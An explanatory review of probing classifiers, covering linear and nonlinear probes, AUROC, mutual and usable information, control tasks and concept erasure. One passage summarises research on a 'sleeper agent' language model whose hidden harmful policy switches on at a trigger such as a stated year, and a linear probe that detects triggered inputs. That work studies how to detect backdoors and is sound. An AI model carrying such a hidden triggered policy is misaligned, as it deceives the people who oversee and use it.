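# How reliable are probing classifiers? The evidence on detecting and removing concepts in neural networks

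## What a probing classifier is and what it is taken to show

A probing classifier, or probe, is a small model that predicts a property of an input from the internal state of a larger neural network. For example, a probe might use a language model's internal state to predict whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. Researchers call the property a concept. They have trained probes for parts of speech, for the names of people and places, for the truth of statements and, more recently, for signs of dangerous behaviour in language models. They train the probe on labelled examples after the network has been trained, and they do not change the network.

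Researchers have used this simple procedure for about a decade, but they disagree about what they can conclude from a high score.

### Activations, layers and frozen networks

A neural network computes its output in stages called layers. Each layer combines the numbers from the layer before it, using weights set during training, and produces a new list of numbers. The list that a layer computes for a given input is called its activation, or representation, of that input. Language models first split text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and each layer then produces one activation per token. BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018 and that much of the probing literature examines, has 12 layers in its smaller version, and each activation is a vector of 768 numbers. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) lists two models from the open Pythia family,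 one with 24 layers and 1,024 numbers per activation, and a larger one with 16 layers and 2,048 numbers per activation.

Nobody chooses what a network's activations represent. Training adjusts the weights to improve the network's performance on its main task, which for BERT is mostly predicting missing words, and any information the activations carry about grammar or truth is a by-product.

Freezing a network means keeping its weights fixed while the probe trains. Otherwise the network's activations could change to suit the probe, and the score would apply to a different network from the one under study. For this reason, Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, blocked the training signal from passing from the probe back into the network. They compared probes to thermometers that measure the temperature at many places at once.

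### Training a probe, step by step

In the sentence "The boy that holds the keys goes to the movies", the subject, *boy*, is singular, so the verb is *goes*, although the plural *keys* is closer to it. BERT's main task is to predict hidden words, and if the verb is hidden, a good model gives *goes* a higher probability than *go*. The probe only classifies an activation from inside BERT as "singular" or "plural".

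The researcher begins by collecting labelled inputs. Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, used a public collection of Wikipedia sentences labelled with the position and number of each subject and verb. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, drew 29,985 sentences from the same collection, each with at least one noun of the opposite number between subject and verb. They trained on 23,987 and kept 5,998 for testing. No text leading up to a verb appeared in both sets, so the probe could not succeed on the test sentences by memorizing the training ones.

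The researcher then runs every sentence through the frozen network once and stores the activation of one layer at one position. The position strongly affects what a probe can recover. Lasri and colleagues read BERT's activations at the noun, at the verb, and at the gap where a hidden verb belonged. At the noun and the verb, a linear probe could recover grammatical number almost completely from every layer. At the gap, it could recover nothing from the input vectors, because the gap looks the same whichever verb is hidden. The information then built up layer by layer and was nearly complete by the middle of the network. Storing the activations saves time. With an image classifier, Alain and Bengio could run about 100 examples a second through the network but read about 6,000 a second back from disk.

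The third step is to fit the probe. For two classes the usual choice is logistic regression:

p(singular | h) = σ(θ · h + b)

Here h is the stored activation, θ is a list of weights with one entry for each number in h, b is a constant, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) maps z to a value between 0 and 1. For BERT, this gives 769 parameters to fit. Training adjusts them to minimise the cross-entropy loss, which is the average of −log p over the training sentences, where p is the probability the probe gives to the correct label. The problem is convex, so training can't get stuck in a local minimum that is worse than the global one. With more than two classes, the probe has one set of weights per class.

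Geometrically, θ is a direction in a 768-dimensional space. The probe measures how far an activation lies along that direction and classifies it as singular if it is beyond a certain point. To classify a whole text, a probe can average this measurement over all the tokens. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) uses this form of linear probe as a baseline.

Last, the researcher runs the probe on the held-out sentences and scores its answers.

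### Accuracy and AUROC

Suppose the held-out set has five sentences, and the probe estimates the probability that each has a singular subject. It gives 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 to the three sentences with singular subjects, and 0.6 and 0.1 to the two with plural subjects. If it answers "singular" whenever the probability exceeds 0.5, it gets three of the five right, an accuracy of 60%. With a threshold of 0.65, the same probe gets four right, an accuracy of 80%.

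AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on a threshold. Google's online lesson *Classification* defines it as the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one. The five sentences make six pairs of one singular and one plural, and the probe ranks the singular sentence higher in five of them, so its AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Studies of probes as detectors often report AUROC because the right threshold varies by use, depending on how harmful a false alarm is compared with a miss.

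High accuracy can also be misleading, because a trivial rule may score nearly as well. Only 33.1% of the sentences that Wang and colleagues used have singular subjects, so always answering "plural" would score 66.9% on their test set. A rule based only on the last token before the verb, which gives the answer that most often accompanied that token in training, scores 84.7%. A probe with 85% accuracy would therefore barely beat this rule. Some researchers balance the classes. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) used 600 singular and 600 plural prompts to study the same kind of agreement, so always giving the same answer would score exactly 50%.

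### Linear and nonlinear probes

The logistic regression above is a linear probe, because it bases its prediction on a weighted sum of the activation's numbers. A nonlinear probe, usually a small network called a multilayer perceptron, has one or more hidden layers between the activation and the prediction. It can detect patterns that no weighted sum captures, such as a concept that is present when exactly one of two numbers is positive.

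Most researchers have preferred linear probes. Alain and Bengio considered multi-layer probes but thought them premature, because training them is no longer a convex problem. Others worried that a powerful probe would learn to compute the concept itself instead of detecting it in the network's representations. *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (2026), a study of spatial reasoning in language and vision-language models, chose linear probes for this second reason after trying both kinds. The nonlinear probes scored higher overall, but both kinds showed the same pattern across layers. For one of the models, accuracy rose up to layer 20 and then fell through layer 28. There is also an information-theoretic argument for using the strongest probe available.

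### Where the method came from and why it spread

Neuroscientists used a similar technique first, training linear classifiers on brain scans to find out what a person is seeing or thinking about. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes linear probes as heavily inspired by that work. Each point in a brain scan averages over hundreds of thousands of neurons, whereas a researcher can read every number in an artificial network exactly.

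*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2022), the standard critical survey of the method, traces its use in language research to two 2015 papers, one by Köhn and one by Gupta and colleagues. Both trained classifiers on word embeddings, which represent each word as a fixed vector, to see which grammatical and semantic properties the vectors carried. Over the next three years, other groups extended the idea to translation systems and to vectors for whole sentences.

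Alain and Bengio arrived at the idea separately, through work on image recognition. They put a probe after each block of ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, and trained each probe to predict those classes. The probes' error fell at almost every block, from 94% after the first to 31% after the sixteenth, although nothing in the network's training required the intermediate layers to make the classes linearly separable. They also built a deliberately excessive network of 128 layers, with a shortcut that bypassed the first half. It trained successfully, but probes revealed that no useful signal was passing through the bypassed half.

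Those early image probes predicted the same thing the network itself was trained to predict. In language research, the probe usually predicts something else, such as grammatical number in a network trained to predict words. This change causes much of the later difficulty, because researchers must use a probe's success at one task as evidence about a network that performs another.

*Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of ways to analyse and modify language models, lists among the practical advantages of simple probes that they are lightweight and allow broad sweeps while the model stays frozen. Wang and colleagues, for example, fitted nearly 55,000 probes. These covered 12 concepts at every layer of two Pythia models, at 19 points in the models' training, with three random seeds and a matching set of probes trained on random labels. The main runs took about 105 hours of graphics-processor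 time, or roughly seven seconds a probe.

What comes out is a number for each layer, which researchers can plot and compare. Jawahar, Sagot and Seddah (2019), in *What does BERT learn about the structure of language?*, trained classifiers to predict the number of a sentence's subject from each of BERT's layers, with these accuracies:

| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
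| Accuracy (%) | 77.6 | 82.5 | 82.0 | 81.9 | 85.8 | 88.1 | 87.4 | 87.5 | 87.6 | 87.1 | 85.7 | 84.0 |

The peak in the middle fits their wider finding that BERT's middle layers carry most of the information about syntax. But accuracy depends on the test sentences as much as on the layer. In a second experiment, the same researchers predicted whether a hidden verb was singular or plural. At layer 8, accuracy was 95.7% when no noun of the opposite number stood between the subject and the verb. With four such nouns, it fell to 45.5%, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

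One limitation of probing classifiers is that researchers must choose a concept in advance and have labels for it. Belinkov points out that much of the work has therefore relied on existing annotated datasets, often in English.

### Four claims that rest on a high score

Belinkov found that researchers had described good probing results in terms such as the "quality" of a representation and the "readability" or "extractability" of the information in it, often without defining them. Researchers had also treated low scores as evidence that a concept was absent or at least unusable. Across this work and later work on removing concepts and monitoring language models, researchers have used high scores to support four different claims.

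The most modest claim is that the concept is decodable, meaning that a specified kind of probe can predict it from the activations. Jawahar and colleagues' table supports such a claim about subject number in BERT. Information theory helps to establish what quantity the probe's score estimates. Controlled comparisons, such as control tasks with random labels, help to separate what the activations contain from what the probe learned during its own training.

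A stronger claim is that the network uses the concept, so that changing its representation of the concept would change its output. Researchers easily slip from claiming that a concept can be decoded to claiming that the network uses it. *Understanding Large Language Models* reports that a linear classifier could best tell true statements from false ones in the middle layers of small language models such as Llama-3-8B, and concludes that the model "is determining the truth of a statement" by that stage. That conclusion is about what the model does with its activations, but the experiment only shows what can be decoded from them. Lasri and colleagues explain that a network can use a property only if it is extractable from the activations, but that an extractable property may play no part in the predictions. The classifier's score cannot show whether the network uses the property because, as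 Belinkov observes, the procedure no longer involves the network's main task once the activations have been stored. Evidence about use comes from interventions, in which a researcher alters the activations while the network is running and checks whether, say, BERT still prefers *goes* to *go*.

The claim about removal starts from the direction θ. A researcher can subtract from every activation the part that lies along θ. The probe's measurement is then the same for every sentence, so the probe can do no better than a constant guess. This result doesn't show whether the concept is gone from the activations or whether this particular probe can no longer detect it. The difference matters to a developer who wants a hiring model not to use gender, and many methods, known as concept erasure, have been developed to address the problem. The evidence includes mathematical proofs of what no predictor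 of a given kind can recover after the edit, tests in which the concept is correlated with the main task, and audits in which someone trains new and stronger probes on the edited activations.

The last claim is that a probe will detect the concept in cases unlike those it was trained on. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on the inner workings of neural networks, gives an example from 2024. MacDiarmid and colleagues studied a "sleeper agent", a language model with a hidden harmful policy that a trigger switches on. The trigger might be a prompt that gives the year as 2024, where 2023 would leave the model behaving normally. The researchers built a linear detector from a few contrasting prompts, such as a question about whether the model was doing something dangerous, answered "yes" in one version and "no" in the other. Although none of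 these prompts had to contain the trigger or the harmful behaviour, the detector picked out triggered inputs with an AUROC above 99%. A claim of this kind can hold even if the network never uses what the probe reads, because the probe only needs a signal that accompanies the concept. But it depends on how the new cases differ from the training data, a difference known as distribution shift. The evidence for or against it comes from transfer tests, which try a probe on data of another kind, and from experience with probes in deployed systems.

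Barez and colleagues treat probing mainly as a way to generate hypotheses that other methods should test. The uses they consider appropriate include establishing that information is present, comparing layers, auditing for sensitive information, and early detection or triage before further analysis. They consider it inappropriate to use probing results to claim that a model uses a concept, to conclude from a low score that a concept is absent, or to judge a model's safety.

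## Information theory: what a probe's score can measure

In information theory, which Claude Shannon founded in 1948, a message carries information about something if knowing the message reduces uncertainty about it. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) applied this definition to probing in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*. They concluded that researchers should use the most accurate probe they can train, however complex, contrary to the usual advice to keep probes simple. They also concluded that a perfect probe would reveal nothing about the network, and much of the later theory is an attempt to solve this problem.

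### Entropy and mutual information

Entropy measures how uncertain a label is before anyone looks at the activation. For a concept C with possible values c, it is

H(C) = −Σ p(c) log₂ p(c)

where p(c) is the share of cases with value c, and the sum runs over all the values. The unit is the bit. If singular and plural subjects are equally common, the entropy of grammatical number is 1 bit. In the sentences that Wang and colleagues used, where plural subjects outnumber singular ones by two to one, it is about 0.92 bits. For part of speech in English text, with 16 possible tags, Pimentel and colleagues estimated 3.61 bits.

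Knowing the activation R usually leaves less uncertainty. The conditional entropy H(C | R) is the average that remains, and mutual information is the reduction:

I(C; R) = H(C) − H(C | R)

It is zero if the activation has no statistical relation to the label, and equals H(C) if the activation determines the label completely.

Nobody can calculate H(C | R) directly, because that would require the true probability of every label given every activation. A probe supplies its own estimates of those probabilities. Its cross-entropy, expressed here in bits by taking logarithms to base 2, has two parts:

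cross-entropy = H(C | R) + average KL divergence

The KL divergence measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the true ones, and it is never negative. The cross-entropy is therefore at least as large as H(C | R), which gives a lower bound on mutual information:

I(C; R) ≥ H(C) − cross-entropy

The probe in the earlier five-sentence example gave the correct labels probabilities of 0.9, 0.7, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.9, so its cross-entropy is 0.69 bits. The labels, three singular and two plural, have an entropy of 0.97 bits. Subtracting the cross-entropy from the entropy gives an estimated bound of 0.28 bits. The calculation is the same for a real test set, but five sentences are far too few for a reliable estimate, and on any finite sample the estimate can exceed the true value by chance.

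### The argument for the strongest probe

A probe with a lower cross-entropy gives a tighter bound on mutual information, so a researcher estimating that quantity should choose the best-performing probe, however complex it is. Pimentel and colleagues trained 50 multilayer perceptrons for each estimate, varying their depth and size, and kept the one with the lowest cross-entropy on validation data. For English parts of speech, the probe they chose for BERT left 0.23 of the 3.61 bits of uncertainty unexplained, so it accounted for about 94%.

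Hewitt and Liang asked in 2019 whether a high score shows that the activations encode linguistic structure or only that the probe has learned the task. Pimentel and colleagues called this a false dichotomy, arguing that a probe can learn to predict part of speech from activations only if the activations carry that information. On their view, a weak probe gives a loose bound and makes researchers more likely to miss information that is there. For the same reason, they rejected choosing probes by selectivity, which penalises a probe for being able to memorise random labels.

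### Why activations hold no more than the input

A network computes its activations from its input, and a theorem called the data processing inequality limits what any such computation can achieve. If X is the input and f is the part of the network up to the probed layer, then

I(C; f(X)) ≤ I(C; X)

All the information about syntax in BERT's activations was already in the sentence. If f is also one-to-one, meaning that no two sentences produce the same activations, then the network loses no information either, because one could in principle recover the sentence from its activations. Recovering it is also a computation, so the inequality applies again and gives I(C; X) ≤ I(C; f(X)). Together, the two inequalities imply that I(C; X) = I(C; f(X)).

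This result means that a network cannot have "learned" a concept in the sense that training added information about it to the activations, because the input already contained all of that information. A perfect probe would score the same on a trained network, on an untrained one-to-one network and on the raw text. Its score would measure how far sentences determine the label, which is a fact about the language. Pimentel and colleagues wrote that, in information-theoretic terms, looking for syntax in activations is "nonsensical".

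They assumed that BERT is one-to-one because there are only countably many sentences but uncountably many vectors, so two sentences are extremely unlikely to share a vector. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved a similar result for decoder-only transformers, the design behind GPT-2 and Llama. Two different prompts produce different activations at the last token with probability one, both when the weights are random and after any finite number of ordinary training steps. They also compared about 5 billion pairs drawn from 100,000 prompts and found no two prompts with the same activation. For GPT-2 Small, they recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens each without error from the activations of one layer, in an average of 28 seconds. Their method needs the activations at every position, although the theorem implies that the last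 one alone identifies the prompt.

The theorem assumes exact arithmetic. Computers round, but the researchers found no collisions even in models with heavily rounded weights. The theorem also doesn't cover every vector a researcher might probe. For example, BERT's input vector at a hidden verb contains no information about whether the verb is singular or plural. Where the theorem does apply, Nikolaou and colleagues point out that a probe's failure cannot mean the information is missing.

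### Real probes are not perfect

Pimentel and colleagues compared multilingual BERT with fastText, which gives each word a fixed vector regardless of context. One can work out the word from BERT's activation, so BERT must hold at least as much information about part of speech as fastText does. Yet their estimate for BERT was higher in only five of the eleven languages. It was 0.16 bits higher than the estimate for fastText in English but 0.13 bits lower in Turkish, which is impossible for true mutual information. The researchers attributed the negative differences to the difficulty of training good enough probes on limited data. On a task that depends more on context, labelling the grammatical relation between two words, the estimate for BERT was higher in every language, but by at most 12% of the total uncertainty.

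These results suggest that the probes' scores measured how easily the probes could extract the information. The paper acknowledges that BERT may make syntax easier to extract and calls for a rigorous definition of ease of extraction.

Simplicity alone is a poor criterion for choosing a probe. Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020), in *Pareto Probing*, found that by this criterion the best representation for predicting part of speech was a one-hot code, a vector with a single 1 that identifies the word. A simple probe can do little more than look up each word's usual tag, and a one-hot code makes that trivial. They proposed training many probes and reporting the best accuracy at each level of complexity. Even then, fastText often appeared to encode more than BERT on simple labelling tasks. Models that use context showed a large advantage only when the probes had to recover the full grammatical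 structure of a sentence.

### Usable information

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) defines information in a way that accounts for how hard it is to extract. Its motivating example is an intercepted, encrypted message about an enemy's plans. The encrypted text and the plain text have the same mutual information with those plans, because unlimited computation could turn one into the other, but a reader with limited computing power can use only the plain text.

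They therefore fix a class of predictors, V, such as all linear probes. The uncertainty that remains is the lowest cross-entropy that any member of V can reach:

H_V(C | R) = the minimum, over all f in V, of the average of −log₂ f(c | r)

I_V(R → C) = H_V(C) − H_V(C | R)

Here f(c | r) is the probability that predictor f assigns to the correct label c given activation r, and H_V(C) is the cross-entropy of the best predictor in V that ignores the activation. (If no member of V reaches the lowest value, the definition uses the limit that members can approach.) V must allow a predictor to ignore its input, so that usable information is never negative. If V contains every possible predictor, I_V is ordinary mutual information.

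Computation can increase usable information, so the data processing inequality does not hold for it. Decrypting a message, for example, increases the information an ordinary reader can use. Similarly, Alain and Bengio found that their linear probes' errors fell from block to block of an image classifier. The network was making the classes easier for a linear probe to separate, without gaining information about the photographs. "Learned" can then mean that training made a concept easier for a stated class of probes to extract, which experiments can test.

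Usable information is also easier to estimate than mutual information, which is hard to estimate for long vectors. Xu and colleagues proved a bound on the estimation error for usable information. The bound typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of examples, and is looser for more complex classes of predictor.

### An example with four activations

Suppose that a layer produces only four activations, all equally likely, and each has two numbers. Two of the activations belong to label A and two to label B. A linear probe with weights θ₁ and θ₂ and constant b gives them these scores, where a higher score makes A more probable:

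| Activation | Label | Linear score |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | A | b |
| (1, 1) | A | b + θ₁ + θ₂ |
| (0, 1) | B | b + θ₂ |
| (1, 0) | B | b + θ₁ |

The label has an entropy of 1 bit, and each activation determines its label, so the mutual information is also 1 bit. The linear usable information is 0. Both labels have the same mean activation, (0.5, 0.5), and so the same mean score, m = b + (θ₁ + θ₂)/2, whatever the weights. The loss is log₂(1 + e^(−z)) for an A with score z and log₂(1 + e^z) for a B. Both functions are convex, so the average loss for each label is at least the loss at m. The overall cross-entropy is then at least

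½ log₂(1 + e^(−m)) + ½ log₂(1 + e^m) = ½ log₂(2 + e^m + e^(−m))

The right-hand side is smallest at m = 0, where it equals 1 bit. A probe with all its weights at zero reaches this value by always predicting 50%, so no linear probe does better than guessing.

A slightly richer class of probes can recover all the information about the label. The quantity x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂ is 0 for both A activations and 1 for both B activations, so a probe that can multiply x₁ by x₂ can bring its cross-entropy arbitrarily close to 0. A network with one small hidden layer can do the same.

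The example also shows why the choice of score matters. A linear rule that answers A when x₁ + x₂ is below 0.5, and B otherwise, gets three of the four cases right, an accuracy of 75%. The linear usable information is still zero, because it depends on probabilities, not the number of correct answers. Every linear score in this example has an AUROC of 0.5, but *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that equal class means do not guarantee an AUROC of 0.5 in general.

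*Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) uses a similar arrangement of four clusters, one in each quarter of the plane, to study concept removal. The linearly usable information about the concept is close to zero, yet a linear classifier with four classes can identify each point's quarter, which is enough to determine the concept. A network's later layers are more powerful than a single linear probe, so they may use information that such a probe cannot extract.

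### What an activation adds to a baseline

Part of speech depends heavily on the word itself, so a probe's score may mostly reflect word identity, which is present from the first layer, and reveal little about what the network does with context. To correct for this, researchers often train one probe on the activation and another on a fixed word vector, then subtract the second score from the first. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) showed in *Conditional probing* how this subtraction can mislead. An activation that encoded part of speech only for ambiguous words such as *love* would score worse than the word vector, because most words are unambiguous. The difference would be negative even though the activation contained exactly the information the word vector lacks.

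Their solution gives the baseline B to both probes. One probe sees the baseline and the activation together, and the other sees the baseline with zeros in place of the activation. The difference in cross-entropy estimates conditional usable information:

I_V(R → C | B) = H_V(C | B) − H_V(C | B, R)

The researchers applied this to ELMo, a 2018 language model with one layer of fixed word vectors and two layers that use context. Simple subtraction gave 0.20 bits of part-of-speech information in the first contextual layer and 0.16 in the second. Conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20, so about half of the apparent loss came from the second layer retaining less information about the word itself. In RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, part-of-speech information seemed to decay in the later layers, but the part that the word vectors could not supply persisted into much later layers. Conditioning did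 not change the pattern for names and sentiment.

Hewitt and colleagues also replied to the argument from mutual information. A code that assigns each sentence a different whole number has the same mutual information with every linguistic property as BERT's activations, but it is not a useful representation of syntax. They concluded that probing should not aim to estimate mutual information.

### Limited data

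Usable information limits what a probe can compute, but it assumes that the researcher finds the best probe in the class, however many examples that takes. Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, limited the data instead. They treated the probe as a Bayesian agent, which starts with prior beliefs about its weights and updates them after each example. Bayesian mutual information after N examples is

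I_N(R → C) = H_N(C) − H_N(C | R)

where H_N(C) is the agent's cross-entropy when it predicts without the activation, and H_N(C | R) is its cross-entropy when it predicts with it. Plotting I_N against N gives a learning curve, and a steeper curve means that the information is easier to extract. Under technical conditions, I_N approaches the usable information for the probe's class as N grows, or the full mutual information if the class includes the true distribution.

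Unlike the other measures, I_N can be negative. Suppose an agent wrongly believes that two independent fair coins match with probability 2/3. Its cross-entropy for the second coin is 1 bit before it sees the first coin and 1.08 bits afterwards, so the observation has made its predictions worse.

Pimentel and Cotterell saw the same effect in real data. They trained probes on 50 amounts of data, from one example to a whole annotated collection, in Basque, English, Marathi and Turkish. They approximated the Bayesian calculation by using only the most probable weights. With few English examples of grammatical relations, fastText gave positive information, but activations from BERT and similar models gave negative information because the probes overfitted their many dimensions. They also gave each word a random vector. Probes needed much more data to extract part of speech from these vectors than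 from fastText, but with enough data the results were nearly the same. Both kinds of vector identify the word, so they have the same mutual information with its part of speech.

### Choosing a class of probes

These definitions don't determine which class of probes a researcher should use. Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky (2021), in *Probing artificial neural networks*, argue that researchers should state their goal and choose the class to suit it. A company that wants to know whether someone could recover users' gender from stored activations needs powerful probes, because an attacker would not be limited to linear ones. A researcher who wants to know how a network encodes grammatical number needs a restricted class, because a powerful enough probe could extract it from almost any encoding.

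*Reasoning as State Transition* (2026), a paper on how language models' activations change as they reason, defends small probes. It shows that a probe whose weights can store only a limited number of bits cannot memorise a much larger set of random yes-or-no labels, and concludes that a high score on enough complex examples must come from information in the model. The argument rules out memorisation, but a small probe can also succeed because the label is a simple function of the input, as part of speech often is of the word. In that case, a high score is weak evidence of what the model learned in training.

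Another defence of linear probes is the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks tend to encode concepts linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports that researchers had found clearly nonlinear representations in small networks trained to repeat sequences, but knew of no pretrained large language model that used a nonlinear representation of a variable in its computation. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025), Sutter, Minder and colleagues cite several studies as strong evidence that networks encode some concepts nonlinearly. The hypothesis is therefore a reasonable working assumption for many concepts, but a low linear score can't prove that a concept is absent.

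A probe's score always depends on the class of probes considered, and no choice of class can show whether the network uses the concept. Two networks could be identical up to the probed layer, while the later layers of only one use grammatical number to choose between *goes* and *go* and those of the other discard it. Their activations at the probed layer would be the same, so mutual information, usable information and Bayesian information would be the same too.

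Interventions can distinguish the networks, but they too are informative only if the researcher restricts the methods allowed. Sutter and colleagues studied a technique that matches a network to a proposed algorithm by changing the network's activations and checking whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. They proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, an unrestricted mapping between activations and the algorithm's variables can match any network to any algorithm. In one experiment, they obtained a perfect match with language models whose weights were random.

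## Controlled comparisons: random labels, untrained networks and unneeded concepts

A probe's accuracy of 97% is hard to interpret without knowing what the same probe would score if there were nothing to find. Researchers have tested this with untrained networks, with random labels that correspond to no concept, and with networks trained on tasks for which the concept is useless. Probes often scored far above chance in all three cases.

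### Untrained networks

Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, studied LSTMs, networks that read a sentence one word at a time and carry information forward. They trained some as language models and others to translate, predict neighbouring sentences or reproduce their input. They also included untrained LSTMs, with weights drawn at random between −0.1 and 0.1. They then trained a probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units on each network's activations to predict each word's part of speech from 45 possible tags, using news sentences.

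They then varied the number of labelled sentences used to train the probe. The table gives accuracies (%) for the first LSTM layer. The trained network is a language model trained on 63 million sentences, and the baseline assigns each word its most frequent tag in the probe's training data.

| Labelled data | Most frequent tag | Untrained LSTM | Trained LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 89.9 | 93.8 | 96.7 |
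| 10% | 88.6 | 90.6 | 96.0 |
| 1% | 81.8 | 74.5 | 94.8 |

Training the network added only 2.9 points to the probe's accuracy with all the data, but about 20 points with 1% of the data. With 1%, the untrained network also fell below the baseline.

Zhang and Bowman suspected that an untrained LSTM mixes a word with its neighbours but leaves them identifiable, so a probe with enough examples can memorise which combinations go with which part-of-speech tag. To test this, they trained probes to identify a nearby word from a single activation. The probes did better on the untrained networks than on any trained one. The trained networks' advantage on part of speech therefore can't come from preserving the neighbouring words more faithfully.

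Changing the amount of labelled data can reverse a comparison between networks. With all the labelled data, the LSTM layers of every network trained to reproduce its input scored below the first layer of an untrained network. With 1% of the data, the first layer of each of those trained networks scored above it.

Untrained networks also complicate comparisons between layers. Earlier researchers had found that the first layer of a translation network predicted part of speech better than the second. Zhang and Bowman saw the same pattern in an untrained network, with accuracies of about 94% for the first layer and 90% for the second, so at least some of the difference comes from the network's design. A rise or fall across layers is much better evidence of learning if an untrained copy of the network does not show it.

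### Random labels

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, kept the trained network but replaced the labels with random ones. Their control task assigns each distinct word one of the 45 part-of-speech tags at random, with each tag about as common as in real text, and uses that tag for every occurrence of the word. If *run* is assigned "adjective", it counts as an adjective in both "a long run" and "they run".

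These labels have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can learn them only by identifying each word and memorising its label. Each word must keep the same label wherever it appears, because otherwise no probe could beat chance on new sentences and the control couldn't measure memorisation. A probe that memorises perfectly will correctly label every word it saw in training and can only guess at the others.

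Selectivity is the difference between the two scores:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Hewitt and Liang probed the first contextual layer of ELMo, with these results (%):

| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Two hidden layers, 1,000 units each | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
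| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The four probes are almost equally accurate at predicting part of speech. But the large nonlinear probes could also learn an arbitrary tag for almost every word, so their 97.3% accuracy is weaker evidence that ELMo's activations are organised by part of speech. The control shows that these probes could have succeeded by memorising, but it doesn't show whether they did so on the real task.

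The size of the probes helps explain the difference. An ELMo activation has 1,024 numbers, so a linear probe with 45 classes has about 46,000 weights, and a probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units has over a million. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units reduced this to about 10,700 weights and lowered accuracy by 0.1 points. Training on fewer sentences and penalising large weights also raised selectivity. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the probe during training and was then the most popular way to constrain probes, did not reliably raise it. For the probe with two hidden layers, dropout lowered selectivity from 4.2 to 3.4.

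The linear and nonlinear probes also made different mistakes. Hewitt and Liang trained ten linear probes and ten with one hidden layer, and compared their errors by hand. The nonlinear probes often labelled *Systems* in the company name "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun, although the correct tag was singular. They hypothesize that the nonlinear probes detected a plural ending and a proper noun separately and combined them themselves. If so, the probes' answers partly reflected their own computation rather than a distinction in ELMo.

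Choosing a simpler probe can reduce accuracy when the concept is more complex. In a second experiment, the probe had to find the word on which each word grammatically depends. In the control task, each distinct word always pointed to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. A probe with one hidden layer scored 92.3% on the real task and 93.0% on the control, so its selectivity was slightly negative. The nearest equivalent of a linear probe had a selectivity of 6.6 but scored only 89.0% on the real task. Hewitt and Liang concluded that the simpler probe could not access some information about syntax, and that researchers might reasonably choose a nonlinear one in such cases.

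They also used selectivity to compare layers. A linear probe for part of speech scored 97.2% on ELMo's first contextual layer and 96.6% on its second, but selectivity rose from 26.0 to 31.4. On an untrained LSTM given ELMo's word vectors, the probe scored 96.3% with a selectivity of only 20.6. The second layer's higher selectivity suggests that it identifies words less clearly, so a probe that still scores 96.6% on it must depend more on something the network learned. Accuracy alone would barely show this effect of training, because the probe scored only 0.3 points higher on the second layer than on the untrained network.

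### What a control task measures

Accuracy on a control task depends on the network as well as the probe, although Hewitt and Liang described control tasks as learnable only by the probe itself. Subtracting selectivity from accuracy in their results shows that the linear probe scored 75.7% on the control task with the untrained LSTM, 71.2% with ELMo's first layer and 65.2% with its second. The probe is the same in each case, and only how easily words can be identified from the activations differs.

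*Probing via Prompting* (2022) makes this criticism. Its own prompting-based probe was the least selective when judged by control accuracy, but a comparison with a random network suggested the opposite. To find out why, the researchers ran the control task on the random network, and all three probing methods scored substantially lower there than on the trained network. Low selectivity can therefore mean that a probe memorises well, that the activations make words easy to identify, or both.

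Pimentel and colleagues argued that the random-label task is too trivial and too unlike language to be a good standard. A lookup table with no trained parameters can solve it by returning the label it saw for each word, and the most common label for unfamiliar words. They proposed comparing the information in an activation with what remains after applying a function to it, such as one that keeps only the word's identity. Belinkov reports that Zhu and Rudzicz later found the two criteria almost equivalent, both in theory and in experiments.

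Random-label controls suit concepts that belong to words, because words recur and can keep the same random label. Belinkov points out that it is less clear how to construct a control for a concept that belongs to a whole sentence, such as whether the sentence is true, because most sentences occur only once.

### Description length

A probe may eventually learn random labels, but it usually needs more examples or more weights than it does for real labels. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) proposed measuring this effort together with the quality of the probe's predictions.

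Suppose Alice and Bob both have the activations for a set of words, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. If they already shared a trained probe, the average number of bits per label would be the probe's cross-entropy, and labels it predicts confidently and correctly would take almost no bits. But Bob doesn't have the probe, so the total must also include the bits needed to give him one.

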